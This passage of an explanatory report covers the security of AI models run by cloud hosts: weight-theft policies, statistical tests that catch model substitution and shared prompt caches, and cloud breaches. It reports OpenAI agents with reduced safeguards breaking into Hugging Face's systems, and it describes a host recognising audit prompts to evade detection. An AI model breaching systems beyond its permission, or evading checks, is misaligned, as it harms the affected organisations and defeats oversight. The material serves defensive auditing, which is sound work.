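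| SL2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3, despite the similar name. RAND described reducing insider threats as a key goal of SL3, whereas ASL-3 does not cover the insiders with the most access. A participant in Habryka's thread searched RAND's report for "insider" and found that the word almost always referred to employees. However, RAND introduced employees with "e.g.", as an example of insiders, so it may have meant to include others.

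RAND thought that reaching SL5 would take years and require help from national security agencies. The work is still at the research stage. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" projects, which it hopes will provide unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), by August the company was saying that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states using new attacks they developed themselves.

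### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect on 8 July was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each capability threshold and which attackers that argument should cover. This replaces a list of controls for each future level, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid".

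For a model that could help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This probably requires precautions against opportunistic theft. A cloud company's espionage team is neither small nor opportunistic, so the developer could meet this recommendation without mentioning such a team.

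Anthropic recommends much stricter security, roughly in line with SL4, for models that could automate the work of top research teams or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. For automated research, the argument must also cover insiders with the greatest possible access, up to the developer's chief executive.

Anthropic makes an exception that could matter a great deal for hosts. Companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime don't have to treat one another as threats to their weights. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because a regulated company that stole the weights might still use them safely. A developer that also wants to protect its business would still need to worry about a competitor that hosts its weights.

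These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. For the lowest threshold, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy no longer has a clause on third-party environments. The closest provision requires the officer in charge of the policy to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships.

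During the dispute, Karnofsky had said he would push to clarify or revise the rules on insiders. He had also come to doubt that so much specific detail was a good idea, and the rewrite fits that doubt better. An argument could be a good way to deal with hosts because it can explain what would stop a particular host's technicians, but outsiders can evaluate it only if the developer publishes it.

### Ten controls and what they cover

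The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both under ASL-3 protections, were available on Bedrock, Vertex, Azure and Anthropic's own service. Versions for national security work ran on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users needed security clearances and Anthropic did not monitor their use of the models.

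Anthropic considered six categories of attack on its weights, including physical attacks and compromises of cloud infrastructure. It then described ten notable controls. They fall into four groups, and the last column gives a rough judgement of how much each would hinder somebody with physical access at a host:

| What the controls protect | Controls | Effect on a host's technician |
|---|---|---|
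| Anthropic's devices and logins | Approved software only; hardware security keys; approved devices only | Little, since the technician doesn't need an Anthropic laptop |
| Privileged access | A second employee's approval; hourly re-authentication; rejection of requests from unapproved networks | Little, unless the technician also goes through Anthropic's accounts |
| Movement of data | Limits on outgoing bandwidth; restrictions on where weights can be stored; separate network zones | Some, if the thief uses the network |
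| Detection | Central monitoring for unusual activity | Some, if the theft leaves traces in logs that Anthropic receives |

The bandwidth limits, for example, give Anthropic far longer to notice that someone is copying the weights. Copying 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. This should be very useful against a criminal who has broken in from another country, but a technician who copied the weights from a machine's memory to a disk and carried it out of the building would avoid the limit.

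Anthropic enforces its storage restrictions with the cloud's own policy tools, so they depend on the host applying the policy honestly. The restrictions can stop a careless or malicious Anthropic employee from copying weights to the wrong place, but they are a much weaker defence against the cloud provider, which operates the tools.

The list contains only notable controls, and Anthropic may well have others that address physical access. Anthropic also withheld some details for public safety, which is reasonable because a full account would help thieves. Still, nothing on the list gives Habryka a reason to give up his fourth premise.

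The February report doesn't settle the argument about wording either. It keeps corporate espionage in scope and sophisticated insiders out, and it repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider without explaining whether a host's employee can be one. But Anthropic's reason for the exclusion has changed. In May 2025, it wrote that the threats at this level didn't warrant protection against such insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them would require investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The two reasons are compatible, but Anthropic acknowledged a limit on its abilities only in the second.

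### More hosts and more redactions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August again covers weight security, describing the position as of 15 July, according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found ten controls of the same kinds as in February, with the same broad exclusions. It also reported that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. The February list had marked only one such redaction, next to the requirement for a second employee's approval. Readers of the August list can tell that most of the controls have limitations, but not whether a given limitation is trivial or excludes an entire host.

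The August report predicts that the weights will become harder to protect. As Anthropic adds computing capacity from more providers, it has more places to defend, and some of those providers have less mature security than others. Models are also improving faster than defences, so attackers become more capable. And as Anthropic makes Claude harder to misuse or imitate through the normal service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

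Each additional host increases the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. As a hypothetical example, suppose that three hosts each have a 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one host loses them is about 3%. Adding a fourth host with a 5% chance raises the total to nearly 8%. A developer should therefore assess each host separately, because averaging the risks would make the fourth host look like a small change.

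An outside reviewer could read the redacted caveats and say whether they matter. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for one, but thezvi noted that it hadn't done so for the August report. At least 200 employees can read the full version and object to it, which is a real check, but a host or an investor can't know what they have said.

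### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework approaches security mainly through the developer's own practices. For models that reach its "High" capability level, it calls for threat modelling, access on a need-to-have basis, supply-chain security and independent audits. OpenAI rents machines from several companies, and these hosts presumably fall under supply-chain security. That category fits a host less well than a supplier that might deliver faulty software, because a host keeps the finished model on its premises.

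Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels for particular dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 versions, the strictest recommendation was roughly SL4, for models that could automate AI research. Google mostly runs Gemini in its own data centres, so the technicians with physical access work for the same company as the model's developers. They are insiders by any definition, and Google can vet, monitor and dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can only ask its hosts to do so.

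The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, comes closest to dealing with hosts. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most capable models to define which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. It also asks them to keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, to encrypt stored copies, and to use confidential computing while a model is running. These protections apply wherever the weights are, whether the developer or a host runs the machines. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, so a developer can rely on its host's promises if it can argue that they are good enough.

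## What can be tested from outside the service

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a managed model service and measure the replies. Such tests often cost less than a dollar and don't rely on what the host says about itself. But they can detect only things that change the replies or how quickly they arrive, so they miss much of what worries the hospital.

### Comparing two sets of replies

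A customer who pays for Llama, whose weights Meta has published, can't confirm that the host runs it by asking the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could name their family but rarely their size, and that a hidden instruction could get other companies' models to call themselves Llama. Comparing one reply with one from the customer's own copy doesn't work either, because models choose words partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, Cai and colleagues never got identical text from commercial services and their own machines in a test with 100 prompts.

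The customer therefore has to compare many replies at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a standard statistical method, the two-sample test:

1. They chose 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. They collected about ten continuations of each fragment from the service.
3. They collected the same number from a reference copy, which ran Meta's published weights with the same settings.
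4. They measured the distance between the two sets.
5. They checked whether chance could explain a distance that large.

To measure the distance, they compared replies to the same prompt position by position. For example, "The patient went home today" and "The patient is home now" match in three positions. Let A be the average number of matches between two replies from the service, B the average between two from the reference copy, and C the average between a reply from the service and one from the reference copy. In simplified form, the distance is A + B − 2C. If the same model produced both sets, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If A and B are 12 and C is 11, the distance is 2.

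To judge whether a distance of 2 is large, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random into two new sets and measure the distance again, repeating this 1,000 times. If the real distance is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies and found that the replies from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. The 11 included all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of the four on Amazon Bedrock, but none of Microsoft's four. One of Perplexity's was about as far from the real Llama as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. These results are too old to show what the companies run today. They also don't show that anyone cheated, because a host can change a model's replies by compressing the weights, adding a hidden watermark or implementing a setting badly. Still, the Bedrock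 results are a good reason not to assume that a large host runs a published model unchanged.

### Closed models and resellers

The hospital can't get a reference copy of Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. It could use Anthropic's service as the reference, but a match would show only that both hosts were running the same model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) takes another approach, using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that a service displays.

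Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, compared ten gateways (companies that resell access to many models through one interface) with the model developers' own services. They sent 55 questions to each official service and trained a program to recognise each model from features such as its accuracy and the length of its reasoning steps. The program recognised 97% of replies from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. At the gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of replies as GPT-5, depending on the gateway.

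*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that often serve countries where model developers don't sell access. Eleven of 24 endpoints failed a similar test. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose replies looked more like those of GLM-4, a small open model.

It would be unfair to assume that AWS substitutes models as often as an anonymous reseller, and a failed test is weaker evidence when substitution is rare. Zhang and colleagues tried their test on endpoints where they knew the true model. It wrongly flagged 3% of the cases with the correct model and missed 5% of substitutions. If only 10 of 1,000 endpoints at major clouds ran the wrong model, the test would catch nine or ten of them but would also flag about 30 that ran the correct one. About three in four flagged endpoints would then be false alarms, so a customer should repeat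 a failed test before accusing a provider.

A pass can also mislead. At all three resellers tested, the replies matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model the resellers claimed to offer, but accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's service. The hospital should therefore also keep a set of invented letters with summaries its doctors have approved, and regularly check that the service still summarizes those letters well.

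### How many requests are enough?

Suppose a host sends a random 5% of requests to a cheaper model, and a customer can recognise the substitute from one reply. The chance that none of the customer's *n* requests goes to the substitute is 0.95ⁿ, which falls just below 5% when *n* is 59. So 59 requests give the customer a 95% chance of detecting the substitute.

Most substitutes aren't that obvious. If the customer can recognise only half of the substitute's replies, it needs 119 requests. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one genuine reply in 100 looks wrong, a customer who sends 59 requests to an honest host has a 45% chance of getting at least one false alarm. The customer therefore has to count suspicious replies and raise the alarm only when the count exceeds a threshold.

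In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. They run the claimed model on their own machine and calculate how surprising each of the service's replies would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. These settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the test corrects for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the replies that still look very surprising. The threshold comes from genuine replies produced under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

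The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that they classed as honest. The chance of catching a substitute with 200 requests varied enormously:

| Claimed model | Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, long replies | A smaller-running Gemma 4 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, long replies | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, long replies | Qwen 3.6 27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
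| Qwen 3.8 27B, short replies | Qwen 3.6 27B, from another provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, long replies | Qwen 3.6 27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

When the substitute answers 5% of requests, a customer who sends 200 gets about ten replies from it. For short Qwen replies, the test detected a substitution only when at least eight replies were surprising, so most of those ten would have had to be surprising. More requests often help, but doubling the number to 400 made no difference in the last row. The same older model was much easier to detect when it came from another provider, so the substitute's settings seem to matter a great deal.

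Earlier tests were worse at detecting partial substitution. When Mei and colleagues made the same allowance for honest differences, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test never caught a 10% substitution in 200 short replies. Cai and colleagues had already found that the original test did no better than chance when a compressed model supplied 20% of the replies.

The figure of 59 also depends on the host picking requests at random. A host might instead use the cheaper model only at busy times. If it did so for 72 minutes every afternoon, which is 5% of the day, a customer who ran its tests at night could send thousands of requests without reaching the cheaper model.

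### A host that recognises the test

A dishonest host could look for familiar test questions and send them to the genuine model. If it recognised four tests out of five, the substitute would answer only 1% of tests instead of 5%, and the customer would need 299 requests instead of 59 for the same chance of detecting it. If the host recognised every test, no number of requests would be enough.

Many tests are easy to recognise because they make requests that real customers rarely make, such as asking for ten continuations of the same Wikipedia fragment. The test in *API-TAIL* is harder to spot because it uses ordinary prompts and needs only one reply to each. The hospital could make its own checks harder to spot by mixing invented discharge letters into its normal traffic, from its usual account and during working hours.

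Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test then available could reliably catch a determined host. They saw more promise in hardware that proves which software is running, but the host has to agree to provide it. Ordinary tests are much more useful for catching an honest host's mistakes, because nobody is trying to defeat them.

### Watching for changes

A hospital that has approved a model mostly needs to know whether it is still getting the same one. This is easier to test because the hospital can compare new replies with the service's earlier ones, even for a closed model. The same comparison can check AWS's description of the models on Bedrock as static after release.

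*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a model served through an API. The tester sends the letter "x" and requests one token, along with the log probabilities of the leading candidates, which show how likely the model was to produce each one. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

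Researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, including two on Azure and none at OpenAI. When they asked providers about some of the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software, so outsiders couldn't tell what had changed without the providers' help.

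Many customers can't use this method because their service doesn't return log probabilities. Only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Bedrock and Anthropic among the services that didn't. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that needs only the text of the replies.

An audit may also raise an alarm when the model has not changed. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports tests in which an audit flagged a different model 78% of the time. It flagged the same model 8% of the time after a small change in temperature, and 61% of the time after a change in reasoning effort alone. The hospital should ask the host about its settings before it concludes that the model is different.

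### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude had got worse. The next month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the problem to three infrastructure faults and denied that the company ever reduces quality to cope with demand. The postmortem is useful because it gives separate figures for different hosts.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. The last column below applies the earlier calculation, again assuming that one reply is enough to recognise the fault:

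| Service | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Requests needed for a 95% chance of meeting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 16% in the worst hour | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at its peak | About 1,700 |
| Google Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | More than 700,000 |

Even these numbers are too optimistic for some customers because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one of a customer's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. One customer could therefore get a run of bad replies while another saw nothing wrong.

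The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English prompts. The third came from a compiler error that could make the system discard the most likely next token. Both affected only Anthropic's own service. A hospital that compared Bedrock with that service in late August might have found a difference and wrongly blamed AWS for a fault in Anthropic's service.

Anthropic missed these faults at first, although it could see far more than any customer. Its standard evaluations didn't catch them, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Customers' complaints led to the investigation, which suggests that a hospital should record and report bad summaries even if it can't explain them.

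### Timing the cache

Cached prompts get faster answers, so customers can test one part of tenant isolation by timing responses. If a hospital's prompt speeds up the response to another customer's prompt, that customer can learn something about what the hospital sent.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* tested whether accounts shared a prompt cache. A "victim" account sent a prompt made of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the time until the first token arrived. For comparison, the test also timed new random prompts. It used 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

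The researchers tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using a test that costs a few dollars. Eight of the providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared at least one model's cache between unrelated customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, which both shared the cache of an embedding model, a model that turns text into numbers for searching. The researchers reported their findings to the providers at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

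The weakness let an attacker check a guess about how someone else's prompt began. The researchers couldn't recover unknown prompts from real services, because one wrong token breaks the match. But they warned that recovery might be easier if many prompts follow a known template with gaps for personal details, as discharge letters often do. The hospital could protect itself by starting each prompt with a random string, though it would lose the savings from caching.

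*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) treats shared caches as a continuing problem and cites three attacks that reconstructed victims' prompts every time. Some of the earlier attacks worked only in simulations that gave the attacker unrealistic advantages, so this success rate probably doesn't apply to commercial services. The paper proposes tying each cache entry to the customer who created it, which would stop the sharing.

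A timing test can miss a cache. DeepSeek openly cached prompts, and its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, but the researchers found no difference in speed. If the hospital runs this test with two accounts of its own and finds nothing, it has some evidence of isolation, but it still doesn't know whether other stores, such as logs, are separate.

### What replies reveal about the weights

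A developer, by contrast, worries that a customer could learn too much from the interface. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

The attack exploits the model's last layer, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In OpenAI's "ada" model, that list had 1,024 numbers, so the scores could vary in only 1,024 independent ways, however many sets an attacker collected. The attacker can therefore work out the length of the list, and then the layer itself, apart from some ambiguity that doesn't affect the output.

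One layer isn't enough to run the model, so this was far from the theft that developers fear most. It also depended on detailed scores from the interface. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers later removed or restricted the feature that made this possible. Such restrictions make it harder for customers to detect a changed model, because detailed scores are the best evidence of one. Chauvin and colleagues want customers to demand more access to log probabilities, which developers have good reason to limit.

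### What leaves no trace in a reply

A customer can test which model it is getting, whether the model has changed and whether some caches are shared. Deletion, staff access and copying of weights are much harder to test because they need not affect the model's replies. For example, AWS could keep a letter for 300 days instead of 30 without changing any later summary.

To detect whether outsiders are reading its letters, the hospital could send one about an invented patient, with a phone number and email address that appear nowhere else. If a stranger used either one, the hospital would know that the letter had leaked, though it would still have to rule out its own staff as the source. If nobody did, it would have learned almost nothing, since most people who read or copied the letter would have no reason to contact the patient.

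If a thief sold access to a stolen copy of a model's weights, the developer might recognise its model with the same tests that customers use to check whether a service has substituted a different model. The developer could not run these tests if the thief kept the copy for private use.

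## Flaws, breaches and court orders in deployed services

Customers sometimes learn of a host's failure from their own logs, security researchers or court papers, even when the model's replies show no sign of it. Few of the known cases began in a model service like Bedrock. Most involve sign-in systems and shared machines that model services also use, or laws that also apply to them, so these cases matter to the hospital even when the stolen data was email.

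### The stolen signing key

In May 2023, hackers with apparent ties to the Chinese state began reading mailboxes on Microsoft's Exchange Online at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. Customers had assumed that nobody could read their email without a valid login and that Microsoft would notice a forged one, and both assumptions failed. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major security incidents.

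When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a sign-in token, a temporary digital pass signed with a secret key. Other parts of the cloud accept any token with a valid signature. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. Microsoft intended the key only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Exchange Online's checks, tokens signed with it also gave access to organisations' mailboxes. The hackers could therefore have read essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

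Encrypting the stored email would not have stopped the attackers, because the service decrypts a mailbox for anyone with a valid pass. The stolen key would therefore have defeated both access control and encryption, even if a customer had counted them as independent safeguards.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after an outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm to alert staff that an old key still worked.

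The State Department's security staff first noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, a detection rule that the department had written produced several alerts, and the department contacted Microsoft. The rule relied on a log of access to mailbox items, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. The Board heard that the intrusion might have begun before the date Microsoft published, because logs normally went back only 30 days.

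By late June, Microsoft had cancelled the key and the credentials made with it. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers got the key, but nine months later it still didn't know. In September 2023, it had published a post saying the key had probably leaked through a file saved after a system crash. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file and told the Board so in November, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024. Customers who treat a provider's statements as evidence may therefore be relying on one that the provider already knows is inaccurate.

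The Board called the intrusion preventable, partly because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended that cloud companies provide basic security logs at no extra charge, and Microsoft has since given more customers access to them. The hospital can likewise turn on prompt logging in Bedrock, where it is off by default. An alert for calls at odd hours or from unfamiliar addresses might then catch an intruder with a forged pass, though logging alone won't stop one.

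### A flaw that reached nearly every tenant

Microsoft responded with a security programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to clear out old weaknesses. One of those weaknesses remained until July 2025, when the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found it while preparing conference talks.

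Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* reports that a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations, could have let an attacker take over every tenant (an organisation's separate area of the system) in the world, except probably those in separate national clouds. Customers had assumed that someone who controlled one tenant couldn't use it to take over another. Microsoft's services, when communicating with one another, used undocumented tokens to impersonate users, and an older interface failed to check which tenant a token came from. Foundry customers also sign in through Entra ID, so a takeover could have exposed their model settings, logs and fine-tuned models.

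The Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability* says that Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July and Microsoft fixed it three days later, on 17 July. Practical 365's *Death by Token* notes that the flaw had gone undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, which Microsoft launched in November 2023, so it was probably at least 20 months old.

Customers could see very little of this. In a notice published on 4 September, Microsoft told them they didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek objected that this could give them a false sense of security, since an intruder could have entered without leaving a trace. ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* reported no apparent exploitation, and there's no particular reason to doubt that. But customers with no trace to look for couldn't check it, so they had to add the claim that nobody had used the flaw against them to their trust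 assumptions.

The notice was still an improvement. The Cyber Safety Review Board had complained that cloud companies didn't always publish flaws they could fix without their customers' help, and in 2024 Microsoft promised to publish the critical ones. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, gives this flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and tags it as affecting a service that only the provider runs. Under the older practice, customers might have learned about it only from Mollema.

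### Running strangers' models on shared machines

A model file can contain program code as well as weights, so a host that runs models supplied by its customers may be running an attacker's code. Customers assume that the host keeps that code away from their models and data.

In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz tested this assumption at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Its researchers uploaded a malicious model and used it to get into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Wiz concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' models this way. Those customers would have had no obvious way to notice someone copying a private model. Wiz also found that an attacker could have taken over the system Hugging Face used to build software, and perhaps attacked customers through it.

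Wiz also broke into services run by Replicate and SAP. All three companies worked with the researchers to fix the problems. Ami Luttwak of Wiz told TechTarget that many AI hosts separated their customers with containers, which package programs so that several can share one machine's operating system. He didn't consider containers a strong enough barrier between customers, because they are often misconfigured and people keep finding ways out of them. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues*, Wiz believed that many other AI hosts would face the same problem.

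The separation can also fail in software that a host gets from somebody else. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) lists Nvidia's Container Toolkit among Wiz's findings. Many AI hosts use this software, which gives containers access to GPUs. In July 2025, Nvidia released a fix for a flaw Wiz had found in the toolkit that could let a malicious container take control of the whole machine. A company that ran its own GPUs could install the fix and confirm that it was in place, but a customer of a managed model service had to assume that the host had installed it, and usually couldn't find out whether the host used the toolkit at all.

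*ModeLeak* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, describes related weaknesses in Google's Vertex AI. Someone with permission to run custom training jobs could gain much wider access to a project's data than the customer had granted. Separately, if a customer deployed a malicious model from a public source, that model could copy the other fine-tuned models in the same project. Google fixed both flaws. Neither gave one customer access to another's project, but an attacker could still have stolen the hospital's model fine-tuned on patient letters if a hospital engineer had deployed a malicious model from the internet.

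These cases are more worrying for customers of services that run uploaded models than for a hospital that only sends prompts to Claude, but many large hosts offer both kinds of service. The hospital could ask AWS whether its letters ever pass through machines that also run other customers' code and, if so, what besides containers separates the letters from that code.

### Two intrusions in 2026

Two years after Wiz's tests, Hugging Face had another intrusion, this time by AI agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible and that it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation.

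Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems to Saturday, 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on the Monday, and its investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions. The company first misstated the length of the intrusion, then clarified that the agents had been active for about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own infrastructure. Customers need the correct dates to work out which of their files were at risk, which is a good reason to check for corrections after the first announcement.

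Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that its response that weekend was too slow. It advised customers to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which were probably the only useful steps they could take.

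In October, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) gives both companies' accounts. Cathedral said it had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

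The intrusion showed that customers can't assume their account details are safe with Anthropic's suppliers. It is poor evidence that somebody could steal Claude's weights, because companies usually keep payroll and messaging well apart from the machines that run their models. But it does give customers a reason to be suspicious of emails that mention details of their Anthropic accounts.

### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

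One confirmed case proves that a kind of failure is possible. Since 2023, for example, nobody can reasonably claim that a large cloud company's signing keys are impossible to steal. Estimating how often such failures happen is much harder, because the published cases are a selected sample.

Researchers look for flaws where the host permits testing, where a discovery would impress other researchers, and where they already have some expertise. Hosts then decide which findings to publish. Suppose one host has ten serious flaws and publishes eight, while another has twenty and publishes two. A customer who counted the notices would choose the second host, which has twice as many flaws. Microsoft appears often in this section partly because the Board, a government panel, investigated it in unusual depth, though the Board did find its security culture inadequate.

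The sample also mixes flaws with break-ins. The hackers who stole Microsoft's key used it to read people's email. Microsoft fixed the Entra ID flaw before any known abuse, and Wiz's researchers reported what they found so that the hosts could fix it. Counting these flaws as break-ins would exaggerate how much harm customers have suffered, but the flaws still matter because an attacker who found one first would have had no reason to report it.

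A clean record is weak evidence that a host is rarely robbed. If thefts happen at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). A host that suffers an average of one theft a year has an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of three clean years, so three years without a theft rule out only rates above one a year, with 95% confidence. If half of all thefts never come to light, the same record rules out only rates above two a year. The true rate for a large host is probably far lower than either figure, but the evidence for that has to come from what is known about its controls.

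Incidents are more useful for showing which controls would have helped than for estimating how often they happen. The State Department was better off than other victims because it had paid for a log and written its own alert. We can see that this was a good idea without knowing how often keys are stolen.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can also force a host to break a promise. In 2025, ChatGPT users could expect OpenAI to erase deleted conversations within 30 days, and business customers who used its models through the API relied on a similar limit.

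On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, suspended those deletions. She ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon its commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in June.

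The order didn't apply to everyone:

| Service | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted content? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |
| API without zero data retention | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | No |

Deleted chats still disappeared from users' screens, so users couldn't tell from the product that OpenAI was keeping copies. The copies stayed in a separate store, which OpenAI said only a small legal and security team could open. Most people learned about the order from the news or from OpenAI's statement in early June, about three weeks after the order took effect.

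The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to drop it. The order had suspended normal deletion for about four and a half months. OpenAI then went back to its usual practice but still had to keep the data it had already set aside, including data that users had asked it to delete while the order was in force.

This case is the best practical argument for zero data retention. A promise to delete a copy after 30 days can fail at any time during that period, and a court can extend the period indefinitely. If the host never writes the copy, it has nothing to keep under an order to preserve existing records. The protection isn't complete, because a court could in theory order a company to start recording, and zero retention doesn't always cover caches or abuse checks. Still, only API customers without zero retention had to worry about this order.

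The choice of host may have mattered as well. The order was directed at OpenAI, and Microsoft doesn't make Foundry prompts available to OpenAI, so the order presumably didn't cover letters that a hospital sent to OpenAI's models through Foundry. This was more luck than planning, because Microsoft was a defendant in the same litigation and a judge could have given it a similar order.

### Can a developer alter or disable a running model?

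Customers also assume that the model they tested will keep running and keep behaving the same way. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two courts over whether a developer could interfere with a model already installed on someone else's systems.

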